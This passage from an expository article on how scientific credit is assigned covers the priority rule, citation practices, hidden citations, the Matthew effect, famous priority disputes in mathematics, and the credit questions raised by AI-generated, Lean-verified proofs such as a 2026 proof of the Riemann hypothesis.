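# Scientific credit when a result depends on earlier work and on tools

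## What is scientific credit, and why is it hard to divide?

Scientific credit is the recognition a researcher receives for a contribution to knowledge. It builds the researcher's reputation, which leads to jobs, prizes and research money. Most of the credit for a result goes to whoever publishes it first, although almost every result depends on other people's earlier theorems, measurements, software or data. The question of how much credit those people should get is old, but it became more pressing in 2026, when AI systems trained on much of the mathematical literature began to produce proofs of famous open problems.

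### Recognition in place of ownership

A mathematician who publishes a theorem cannot sell it as a carpenter sells a chair, because anyone can then use it for free. Economists call such things public goods, and markets give people little reason to produce them. *Novelty vs. Replicability*, by the philosopher Felipe Romero (2017), summarises economists' account of how science addresses this problem with a weaker kind of ownership. Colleagues, including competitors, recognise a particular person as the discoverer, and that recognition is the reward. Money mostly comes later, as a result of the recognition.

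The classic study of this arrangement is the sociologist Robert Merton's paper *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Merton wanted to explain why otherwise dignified and reserved scientists had fought bitterly for centuries over who found something first, as Newton and Leibniz did. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), he argued that scientists regard a discovery as the property of whoever made it, so a rival who claims the recognition looks like a thief. The owner can't stop others from using the discovery or charge them for it, and has only the right to have colleagues say whose it is. Eugene Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, concluded from Merton's paper that recognition by peers comes first and that wider fame derives from it.

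### Authorship, citation, acknowledgement, naming

Researchers have four main instruments for giving credit, and these are worth very different amounts to the person on the receiving end.

Authorship means being named as responsible for a work. It is the largest share of credit most researchers ever get, because the paper goes on their record and hiring committees read that record. Authors also have to answer for the paper's errors.

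A citation is a reference in one work to another that it uses or discusses. It gives the cited researcher a little standing and adds one to a citation count that employers and funders consult, but it gives them no share in the new paper and no responsibility for it. A plain reference list also doesn't show how much each work mattered, since it lists the paper that supplied the central idea in the same way as a paper mentioned out of politeness.

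An acknowledgement is printed thanks for help that falls short of authorship, such as comments on a draft or the loan of equipment. It usually earns the helper little more than the goodwill of readers who look at the footnote. Romero's paper shows three of the instruments together. Romero is the sole author, cites the philosopher Michael Strevens while attacking his argument, and thanks Strevens and twelve other people in a first-page footnote for discussion and comments.

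Naming and prizes are the rarest forms of credit. Rubin and Schneider list Merton's examples, which include the Nobel Prize, election to bodies such as the Royal Society, the judgment of later historians, and naming a discovery after its discoverer. A name lasts longest and reaches people who will never read the original paper.

Scientific results usually get their names without anyone deciding on them, unlike prizes, which a committee awards. Rubin and Schneider give the example of a well-known model of how neighbourhoods segregate, in which pieces move on a checkerboard. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal and had begun the work in a dissertation twenty years earlier. Schelling went on to write a book that a broad audience could follow, and its readers each learned to connect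 the model with him. No one cheated in this case. Credit accumulates from many separate acts of this kind, which is also why people who are already famous tend to get more of it for comparable work (Merton called this the Matthew effect).

### The priority rule

Priority means having been first to obtain or publish a result. The priority rule is the convention that whoever has priority gets most or all of the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, breaks it into two parts. Scientists earn rewards only for what they actually achieve, whatever their talent and however hard they worked. And only the first discovery of a thing counts as an achievement. Taken strictly, a team that spends ten years on a problem and finishes a week late has achieved nothing. (In practice "first" means first as far as colleagues know. Romero points out that a later discoverer who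 is better at spreading the news can pass for the original one.)

This looks harsh and wasteful, since it gives nothing to most of the people who did the work. Strevens defends it by arguing that it leads researchers to roughly the right projects. His argument builds on one that the philosopher Philip Kitcher made in 1990. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both work.

Suppose a hundred researchers want the same vaccine and can choose between two approaches. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of working and approach B a 20 per cent chance, independently of each other. If the researchers cared only about backing the likelier approach, all hundred would pick A, and nobody would be working on B in the 8 per cent of cases where only B would succeed. Kitcher argued that wanting credit would lead some of them to choose B. Members of a successful team have to share the credit,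 so each researcher compares 0.6 divided by the number of people on A with 0.2 divided by the number on B. The two are equal when 75 people work on A and 25 on B.

So far both teams collect if both succeed. Now bring in the priority rule, under which only the first team collects. Both approaches work in 12 per cent of cases. If each team is then equally likely to finish first, A has a 54 per cent chance of winning the credit and B a 14 per cent chance, and the balance moves to about 80 people on A and 20 on B. Strevens holds that society should want this shift. In much of science a second success adds little to the first, so effort on an approach that will probably lose the race is effort that will probably go to waste. The priority rule draws people away from the weaker approach without emptying it. (These sums leave out the fact that extra people raise a team's chances, which is the reason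 their distribution matters at all.)

Romero objects to the assumption that the winner contributes everything. In an experimental science, the winner contributes something only if the finding is real, and journals award priority before anybody knows that. Referees check the methods but do not repeat the experiment. In 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists reported that only around 39 per cent of the published findings they retested had held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The studies that failed had drawn about as many citations as the ones that succeeded, so they had already received full credit. Anyone who repeats an experiment necessarily comes second and can expect little credit for it. Romero concludes that the priority rule may well be efficient at spreading people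 over new projects but inefficient at producing well-tested theories.

That seems right for laboratory science. It has less force in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof from the page. Mathematics also exposes another limit of Strevens's argument. The argument concerns rivals who pursue the same discovery at the same time, and knowing which of them won does not help anyone decide what the winner owes to the people whose earlier results all the rivals used.

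### When every contribution was necessary

Suppose a mathematician proves a new lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), combines it with results from thirty earlier papers and a long calculation done by a software library, and publishes the resulting theorem. Who should get the credit for the theorem?

Asking what would have happened without each input separates the necessary inputs from the unnecessary ones, but it does not rank the necessary ones. The proof fails without the lemma, the library, or any one of the thirty papers, so all 32 inputs are necessary. If each input deserves credit for the difference it made, then each deserves credit for the whole theorem, and the claims add up to 32 theorems when there is only one. Dividing the credit by 32 fixes the arithmetic, but it gives the deepest paper and the most routine one the same share, which few mathematicians would accept.

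The usual convention escapes by going in order of time. The day before the lemma there was no theorem, the day after there was, and so the lemma's author gets the theorem. Yet the order is partly an accident. Had someone proved the lemma in 1990, and had the library been the last piece to arrive, the same reasoning would hand everything to the programmers. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over all possible orders of arrival, is one attempt to remove the accident.)

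There is still a decent case for the convention. Researchers received credit for the results in the thirty papers when they published them. Everyone in the field could read those papers, and only one person saw what was missing. A large reward for finding the missing piece gives people a reason to look for it. But colleagues decided how much credit to give each of the earlier papers before they could know what it would be useful for. The programmers who wrote the library may never have received any credit, because a program may not count as a publication.

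Inputs can still be ranked by how hard they were to make, or by how easily something else could have replaced them. Losing the library would delay the result by a week if three others can do the same calculation, while losing the lemma might delay it by forty years if specialists had already looked for it for that long. But these are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the people best placed to make them often have a stake in the answer. It is also unclear how far back to trace credit. If each of the thirty papers relied on thirty others, and each of those on thirty more, the theorem depends on 900 papers two steps back and 27,000 three steps back, minus any overlap.

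### Language models, agents and proof assistants

The same difficulty arises when a machine supplies the lemma, and sometimes most of the rest of the proof. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including proofs and computer code. An agent is a language model given a task to pursue over many steps, with tools such as search and code execution. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI used thousands of agents to work on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down.

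A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely adopted is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can verify, which spares them much of the repeated checking by hand. They also build on Mathlib, a shared library of results that others have formalised.

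The largest test of the method so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, which no human has read in full, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. Mathematicians could nevertheless be sure of it within a day, for reasons set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was that statement and not an easier one, and several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Andrew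 Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The code contains a complete record of logical dependence, from the final theorem down through Mathlib to the axioms, but not of intellectual debt. If somebody takes a construction from a 1995 paper and writes it out in Lean without a reference, the checker accepts it just as it would a new construction, because it tests only correctness. A reader who knows the field might spot the debt, but only after reading and understanding the argument, and for the Riemann proof that work had barely begun. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of it, as quoted by McBurnett.

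The Navier–Stokes problem had already shown that a credit dispute can continue even when both sides have machine-checked proofs. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had written about his dealings with OpenAI and about progress that he and Alpöge had made by building on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, reports that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean and that Buckmaster also spoke of Lean-verified proofs. The post's author was still trying to work out what had happened.

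## How does citation share out credit, and whom does it miss?

Lean does not record whose ideas went into a proof, so the reference list has to. In the standard account, from Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), anyone who uses a published result owes its author credit, and each reference gives some of that credit. References also let readers find the source and check it. While a result is new, both are reasons to cite it. Once everybody knows the result, its author is still owed just as much credit, but readers no longer need help finding the source.

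### How a successful idea loses its references

When an idea is new, people who use it cite the paper that introduced it. Some years later somebody writes a survey or textbook that explains it better, and authors begin to cite that instead. Meanwhile, people give the idea a short name and start to use the name without a reference, much as biologists write "natural selection" without citing Darwin. Eventually they may use the idea without even naming it. For example, few people who plot a point with two numbers mention that they are using an idea of Descartes's.

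An idea can become so familiar that people use it without citing its source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. He didn't consider it much of an injustice, since informed colleagues know where the idea came from. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, even wrote in 1975 of "the advantage of being obliterated". Einstein may lose little when physicists working on general relativity rarely cite his 1915 paper, but missing citations matter more to a researcher whose informed colleagues have retired, or whose employer counts citations.

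The best measurement of the problem is in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023). Meng, Varol and Barabási searched the full text of about 700,000 physics papers for hidden citations, places where an author plainly refers to a discovery but cites none of the papers that introduced it. Their program used the sentences around ordinary references to learn which phrases go with which papers. A phrase counted as a catchphrase if more than 95 per cent of its uses belonged to a single topic, and a paper counted as foundational if it drew more than 5 per cent of the topic's references. For example, 1,916 of the 1,919 uses of "quantum discord", a measure of how strongly two quantum systems are linked, belonged to one topic, and a 2001 paper drew about a fifth of that topic's references. Any later paper that mentions quantum discord without citing the 2001 paper therefore counts as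 a hidden citation to it.

The program found 343 such topics. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every visible one. One of the clearest measured cases of obliteration is the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. The paper had 8.8 hidden citations for every visible one.

The average is uncertain. Meng and colleagues matched phrases to topics and then divided the hidden citations among individual papers, a step they call provisional. Their curve for whole topics gives only about 1,000 hidden citations for a topic with 5,000 visible ones. A few papers like the inflation one probably pull the average up. But the strict thresholds also make the program miss many hidden citations, and it can't find the last stage, when people use an idea without naming it, because there is no phrase to search for.

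The study also detected the earlier stages. The chance that a paper naming an idea also cites its source falls by about 20 per cent over 20 years. Much of the credit goes to other works that cite the source. For three of the four topics that the researchers examined most closely, around 60 per cent of hidden citations came with a reference to such a work. For AdS/CFT, a proposed equivalence between a theory of gravity and a quantum field theory, the most common substitute was a review that some of the original authors had helped to write, so the same people still got much of the credit. For a method of calculating the states of many interacting quantum particles, the most common substitutes were two books.

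All this seems to depend on how much people talk about an idea. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely any one of them was to cite its source (a correlation of −0.61), whereas the number of citations the topic already had made almost no difference. Meng and colleagues also found some support for Merton's relaxed view. Among authors with similar numbers of visible citations, those with more hidden ones scored higher on an index of standing in the field, at least for papers with fewer than 3,000 citations. Obliteration may therefore harm citation counts more than reputations. But these authors were already well cited, with an average of 434 visible citations per foundational paper, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary physics paper in the collection.

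### Names and fame

Once people stop citing the original paper, the originator's credit depends heavily on the idea's name. Writers who mention the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang equation name three physicists, while those who mention cosmic inflation name nobody. Meng and colleagues found that 26 per cent of foundational papers had a catchphrase containing a person's name. Those papers had 2.5 authors on average, against 72 for the rest, so large teams are unlikely to get this kind of credit.

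The originators of an idea seldom choose its name. For 79 per cent of the foundational papers, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that colleagues settled on it later. As with Schelling's checkerboard model, they tend to name an idea after the person they learned it from. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed Stigler's law of eponymy, which states that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". As LITFL's *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy* explains, he credited the idea to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. Decision Science News' *Inferring discoverers from discovery names* gives the example of the bell curve, which statisticians call the Gaussian distribution even though Abraham de Moivre published it in the 1730s, decades before Gauss was born. The law is not literally true, since Kardar, Parisi and Zhang did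 write down their equation, but it is a good reason not to treat a name as evidence of who discovered something first.

Fame distorts credit even when everyone's name is on the paper. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). A later paper of his gives the example of the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who published two papers back to back in the same journal in 1966, one on a method and one on what it revealed about natural populations. They had done the work together and took turns at being first author. The second paper, with Lewontin's name first, received about 525 citations, and the first about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, because Lewontin was already well known among population geneticists, the papers' audience.

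They may well be right, but the papers differed in more than the order of names. Population geneticists had an obvious reason to care more about findings on populations than about a laboratory method. Stephen Cole tried to make a fairer comparison by measuring how soon physics papers of similar quality were cited. Papers by authors with bigger reputations were cited sooner. But Cole judged quality by later citations, which fame may also have increased.

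Merton's 1968 paper relied heavily on interviews with Nobel laureates that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted for her doctorate. Merton conceded in 1973 that she should have been a joint author, but the paper still lists only him as author.

### Copied and mistaken references

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to test whether people look at the papers they cite. Among about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, they found 196 with a mistake in the reference, such as a wrong page number. Only 45 of the mistakes were distinct, and one appeared 78 times. They argued that people who repeat somebody else's misprint have copied the reference from another paper's list without consulting the original.

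The simplest estimate treats the 45 people who made a new mistake as readers and the other 151 as copiers, which gives 45/196, or 23 per cent readers. Copiers can also make new mistakes, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper. With probability *R* the author looks up the original, and otherwise copies the reference along with any misprint in it. Either way there is a small chance of a fresh misprint. With *N* citations in total, *T* misprints and *D* distinct ones, the model gives

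*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*),

which comes to 0.22. A further correction, for the fact that the first citation was presumably correct and errors took time to build up, lowers it to 0.17. They settled on about 20 per cent. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's *An introduction to the theory of citing*, they also allow for the fact that citations with misprints contain fewer readers than citations in general.

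The paper wrongly puts the odds of two people independently making the same one-digit error in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. Only 36 such errors are possible (four positions, with nine wrong digits for each), so some of the repeats could be coincidence and the true share of readers could be higher than 20 per cent. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for 78 copies of one misprint, because if all 196 mistakes had been spread evenly over 36 possibilities, each would have turned up five or six times.

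An older study by Robert Broadus gave a much lower figure for copying. He examined 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, and estimated that 23 per cent of the authors had copied the reference. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that Broadus considered only copying from the book, when authors could have taken both references from a third paper. The true share is probably somewhere between the two estimates, which are far apart.

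Copying references from earlier papers affects credit even when the references are correct. If most authors do this, a paper's chance of being cited again depends largely on how many reference lists already include it. One of two equally useful papers can then end up with far more citations because it got a few early ones, even if no one involved is famous.

Authors also cite papers for things that aren't in them. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) report in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that most studies find problems with 10 to 20 per cent of citations, although definitions vary and the full range is 5 to 40 per cent. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) collects examples. In one, researchers reviewed 205 articles that had cited their 2011 study and then felt obliged to state, "In no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes." Such citations still add to the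 group's total, so the researchers get credit for something they didn't do.

A newer kind of citation error takes credit from a work's real authors by listing the wrong names. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked for references in conference papers where more than half of the listed authors had not written the cited work. It found none in the 2021 proceedings it examined and 46 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 15 of 353 papers. Text written by language models is the obvious possible cause, though the count alone can't show that. Only about 4 per cent of the 2025 papers were affected, but every one of that year's proceedings had at least one.

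### Paying debts or persuading readers

In 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued that authors cite mainly to persuade, rather than to credit the work they used, as Merton held. On this view, authors add references to make their claims look well supported, and the best paper to cite is one that readers already respect, whether or not the author learned anything from it.

The most direct test is to ask authors. Bornmann and Leibel describe a 2022 survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, who asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 citations that they had made. For 54 per cent of the citations, the cited work had had little or no influence on them. So at most 46 per cent of the citations were repaying a debt of any size. (Authors might play down what they owe, but it isn't obvious why they would do so about a paper they had chosen to cite.)

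The other 54 per cent were not necessarily there to persuade. Bornmann and Leibel report that literature reviews class up to 40 per cent of citations as persuasive and up to 50 per cent as perfunctory, meaning that authors included them out of routine and the argument would be the same without them. Perfunctory citations fit neither theory very well.

Hidden citations are hard to explain if authors cite to acknowledge debts or to impress readers. Someone acknowledging a debt would go on citing the inflation paper for as long as they used inflation, and someone trying to impress readers would be unlikely to leave out Einstein. The practical purpose that Merton mentioned alongside the debt fits better. Authors cite what they think a reader might need to look up, and stop when they think the reader already knows it. If that is right, the most successful ideas are bound to lose citations, even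 when authors are grateful and honest.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians tend to keep their reference lists short, partly because of how proofs use references. When a mathematician cites "Theorem 4 of" an earlier paper, the citation replaces several pages of argument. Without it, the proof has a gap that a careful referee will notice. A proof that borrows a method rather than a result works through every step itself, so it is complete whether or not it credits the source of the method. Referees who check only that the proof is correct can easily overlook a missing credit for the method.

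The same habit favours the latest step over the first one. Suppose someone invents a way of bounding a quantity in 1962, someone else sharpens the bound in 1985, and a third person sharpens it again in 2019. Anyone who needs the bound will cite the 2019 paper, because it contains the strongest version. If a hundred papers later use the bound, the 2019 paper gets a hundred citations, while the 1962 paper may get two, from the papers that improved its bound. The hundred authors haven't broken any rule, because they cited exactly the theorem they used.

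Some results are known to everybody in a field. Mathematicians introduce these with "it is well known that" or call them folklore, which usually means that specialists can all prove the result but nobody can say who did so first or where a proof is in print. An analyst might prove an inequality in a seminar in 1970 and never write it up. Thirty years later a student puts a proof in an appendix because a referee asked for one, and from then on everyone cites the appendix. The student's proof is useful because it lets outsiders check the result, but the citations now point to the student instead of the analyst who proved it first.

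Naming a method after people preserves some of the credit for it, but the names are often inaccurate. Number theorists speak of the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, for example, although its central idea comes from earlier work by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. It is hard to say how much credit is misplaced in this way. Meng and colleagues covered physics, computer science and some biology, but not pure mathematics. Their method would also work poorly there, because it needs a catchphrase to search for, and a trick reused in many proofs often doesn't have one.

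### Does progress depend on minor papers?

If citations miss this much, it is risky to use them to decide whose work science could do without. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole did so in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). The hypothesis, that great discoveries rest on a mass of minor papers by average scientists, is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who had written that experimental science owes much of its progress to "astoundingly mediocre" men. The Coles examined whom physicists cite and concluded that the reverse was closer to the truth: a small number of physicists produced the work that others built on, and even minor papers drew mostly on the work of eminent physicists. This raised the question of whether governments could stop funding everyone else without slowing science. The Spectator (1972) wrote that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea.

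Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a far larger scale, with almost 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly 10 million of their references. In all four broad fields they studied, the most cited papers referred to other highly cited papers more often than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. They took this as support for what they call the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

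The pattern looks solid, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Although top papers cite other top papers more often, they may still need the rest. In the physical sciences, over 80 per cent of all references went to papers outside the top 1 per cent. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that even the top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether their authors could have succeeded without it. They also note that experimenters depend on technical help that never becomes a paper.

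The more basic problem is that the test uses citations to measure importance, when the fairness of citations is in doubt. If a survey absorbs fifty minor results and everyone cites the survey, the data will show one important work and fifty negligible ones. Bornmann and colleagues hoped that oddities in individual citations would average out over so many papers. Random errors do, but fame, copying and obliteration push credit in particular directions, and more data doesn't remove that distortion. (Bornmann and Leibel later called the random errors noise and the systematic ones bias.) The 2010 study did include a sensible check, a separate analysis of references to papers from the year before, whose eventual citation totals nobody could yet know. The pattern was much the same. This rules out the possibility that researchers picked papers for their high citation counts, but not that they picked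 them for their famous authors.

The Ortega hypothesis is also misattributed. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found that Ortega did not distinguish between great and average scientists in his book, *The Revolt of the Masses*. He thought that specialisation had made all modern scientists mediocre, and he wanted a cultivated elite to run society. The Coles' quotation from the book left out several sentences without marking the gap and got a word wrong, and their 1972 paper gave page numbers from a different edition. These errors spread through the literature on whether citations are a reliable guide to influence. Of seven papers that repeated the quotation, six repeated its errors, and two authors copied someone else's garbled version of the title, *The Revolution of the Masses*.

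Hoerman and Nowicke also found a case that suggests people can copy a misprinted citation even when they have read the original. They were confident that Garfield had read Ortega's book, because one of his essays mentions the title of Ortega's chapter, which no one else in the debate had cited. But in a later article Garfield repeated the Coles' wrong page numbers, so Simkin and Roychowdhury's method would count him as someone who had not read the book.

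## Who gets the credit when several people arrive together or build on each other's steps?

Lewontin and Hubby's two papers reported different things. It is easier to see how colleagues divide credit when two people report the same thing, which happens more often than one might expect.

### Multiple discovery

A multiple discovery is one that two or more people or groups make independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries with only one discoverer need a special explanation. Once a field has the right methods and its researchers care about a problem, he reasoned, several of them will be working on it. Most of those who lose the race leave no record of their work, because they read the winner's paper and drop the project. Scientists also rush to publish and worry about rivals, which suggests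 they expect others to be close to the same result.

Merton had a list of 264 multiples, but a list of multiples can't show how common they are. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way round this in 1963. Imagine a thousand blindfolded men who each reach into a tree with a thousand apples and grab one at random. The proportion of apples with exactly *k* hands on them will be close to 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. Price compared the result with Merton's list:

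| Discoverers | Price's model | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is good up to four discoverers. Price chose a thousand to make the totals agree, so only the proportions between the rows count as evidence. In the model, the men pick 632 apples, and 42 per cent of those are picked by more than one man, so multiples are common but not the norm. But 632 of the thousand men share an apple, so Merton seems to be right from the individual researcher's point of view.

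Scientists who independently make the same discovery are less likely to fight over priority than they used to be. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found that 92 per cent of the cases they examined from before 1700 had led to such a fight, compared with 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Scientists may have got used to coincidences, and publication dates in journals also leave them less to argue about.

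### The cubic equation

Scipione del Ferro, a professor at Bologna, found out how to solve equations such as *x*³ + 6*x* = 20 in about 1515, and told almost nobody. Mathematicians of the time kept their posts and attracted pupils by beating rivals in public contests, so a secret method was worth more than a published one. For *x*³ + *px* = *q*, with *p* and *q* positive, the solution is

*x* = ∛(√(*q*²/4 + *p*³/27) + *q*/2) − ∛(√(*q*²/4 + *p*³/27) − *q*/2).

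In the example, the two cube roots are about 2.73 and 0.73, so *x* = 2.

Del Ferro passed the method to his student Antonio Fior before he died in 1526. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, with thirty problems of this form. By his own account, Tartaglia worked out the method shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty in under two hours. Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, persuaded Tartaglia to reveal the method in 1539. Tartaglia said that Cardano swore never to publish it. Cardano's student Lodovico Ferrari, who said he had been in the house, denied that there was an oath.

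Cardano extended the method to other cubic equations, and Ferrari used it to solve equations with *x*⁴. In 1543 they went to Bologna and saw del Ferro's papers, which proved that Tartaglia had not been first. Cardano took this as permission to publish. His *Ars Magna* (1545) credits del Ferro with the discovery and says that Tartaglia found the rule again and gave it to him. Tartaglia replied in print a year later, complaining mainly that Cardano had broken his promise. The dispute came closest to a verdict in 1548, when Ferrari took Cardano's place in a public debate with Tartaglia in Milan. Tartaglia left after the first day, and Ferrari claimed victory.

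Mathematicians now usually call the solution to the cubic equation Cardano's formula because people read his book, although Cardano had named two earlier discoverers. Schelling's checkerboard got its name for the same reason.

### The calculus

Isaac Newton worked out his version of the calculus in 1665 and 1666 and showed parts of it to a few friends in manuscript. Gottfried Leibniz reached his own version in 1675 and published it in 1684, twenty years before Newton printed a full account. Newton's supporters had some grounds for suspecting Leibniz of copying. The two men had exchanged letters in 1676, and Leibniz had read one of Newton's unpublished manuscripts and taken notes on a visit to London that year.

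In a paper that the Royal Society printed around 1710, the mathematician John Keill alleged that Leibniz had published Newton's calculus under a different name and notation. Leibniz, a fellow of the Society, asked it to make Keill withdraw the charge. In March 1712 the Society, whose president was Newton, appointed a committee made up largely of Newton's friends. In less than two months, the committee reported that "we reckon Mr Newton the first inventor" and that Keill had done Leibniz no injury. It never asked Leibniz for his side. Newton had drafted the report himself, and he later published a long anonymous review that praised it.

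Historians who have since read both men's private papers generally agree that Newton found the calculus first, and that Leibniz found it independently and published it first. In his notes from London, Leibniz copied passages on infinite series but nothing on the calculus, which he already had. The committee was therefore right that Newton was first but wrong to side with Keill. A rule that credited only the first to publish would have given all the credit to Leibniz, who also supplied the notation that students still learn. British mathematicians kept Newton's clumsier notation for about a century, which most historians think held them back.

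### The prime number theorem

The calculus dispute was about whether one man had copied the other. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős fell out in 1948 even though they agreed almost entirely about who had done what.

The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/log *x* when *x* is large. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896, and they still share the credit. Both used complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. Many number theorists doubted that anybody could find an elementary proof, meaning one that avoids complex analysis but isn't necessarily easy.

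In March 1948 Selberg, a Norwegian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, found the crucial inequality. Let *ϑ*(*x*) be the sum of log *p* over all primes *p* up to *x*. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the claim that *ϑ*(*x*)/*x* tends to 1. Selberg proved that for some constant *C* and all large *x*,

|*ϑ*(*x*) log *x* + Σ *ϑ*(*x*/*p*) log *p* − 2*x* log *x*| ≤ *Cx*,

where the sum runs over the primes up to *x*. Let *A* and *a* be the highest and lowest levels that *ϑ*(*x*)/*x* keeps coming back to as *x* grows. The inequality implies that *A* + *a* = 2. If *A* and *a* are equal, both are 1 and the theorem follows, but Selberg had not yet shown that they are equal.

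Erdős heard about the inequality that July from Paul Turán, while Selberg was away. Within days he had used it to prove that for any *c* above zero, there is a *δ* above zero such that at least *δx*/log *x* primes lie between *x* and (1 + *c*)*x* once *x* is large enough. Selberg combined this with his own results and had a full proof about two days later. Roughly, the inequality implies that *ϑ* is near its high level at some numbers and near its low level at others. Erdős's theorem gives enough primes to find a number at the high level and a slightly larger number at the low level. Since *ϑ* never decreases, the two levels must be almost the same, and taking *c* smaller and smaller shows that they are equal.

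Erdős wanted a joint paper, but Selberg wanted each of them to publish his own part. Selberg was annoyed to hear people credit the proof to Erdős and somebody whose name they had forgotten. Later that year he found a way to finish the proof without Erdős's theorem. When a journal consulted Hermann Weyl, a senior mathematician at the Institute, about Erdős's paper, he largely took Selberg's side. Erdős and Selberg published separately in 1949. Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 and Erdős the Cole Prize a year later. Textbooks now generally name them both.

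Selberg had a strong case that the inequality was the deeper contribution. But the first complete proof needed Erdős, and Selberg's later one shows only that he could have found a proof alone with a few more months. That matters only if credit should reward what nobody else could have added, rather than what a person actually added.

### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a three-dimensional space that is finite, has no edge and in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a three-dimensional sphere. In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed using the Ricci flow to answer the question. This equation evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through a metal bar. He developed the method for two decades but could not control all the singularities, places where the curvature becomes infinite.

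Grigori Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, solved this problem in three papers that he posted online in 2002 and 2003. He presented the work as a continuation of Hamilton's programme, and the papers were so brief that three teams began writing out the details. One team, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, published a paper of more than 300 pages in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* in 2006. They called it "A Complete Proof" in the title and the "crowning achievement" of the theory in the abstract.

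Shing-Tung Yau, one of the journal's chief editors, promoted the paper, and many mathematicians felt it slighted Perelman. Yau replied that he had never said Perelman's proof had gaps, only that not everybody understood it. Readers then noticed that an important argument in the paper matched one that Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, another of the three teams, had posted in 2003. In a printed correction, Cao and Zhu credited Kleiner and Lott, attributed the omission to an oversight and apologised. In December 2006 they also issued a revised version titled "Hamilton–Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture", in which they claimed only to give "a detailed exposition".

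The 2006 dispute over Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was about how much credit a mathematician earns for writing out a proof that someone else has published in compressed form. People often list it as a priority dispute, though nobody was racing Perelman by then. Specialists decided that such work earns credit for exposition, and the prize committees agreed. Perelman still turned down their prizes, the Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's million dollars in 2010. He said of the Clay prize that Hamilton's contribution had been no smaller than his own.

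### Hilbert's tenth problem

In the tenth problem on his 1900 list, David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. It took four people more than twenty years to prove that no such procedure exists.

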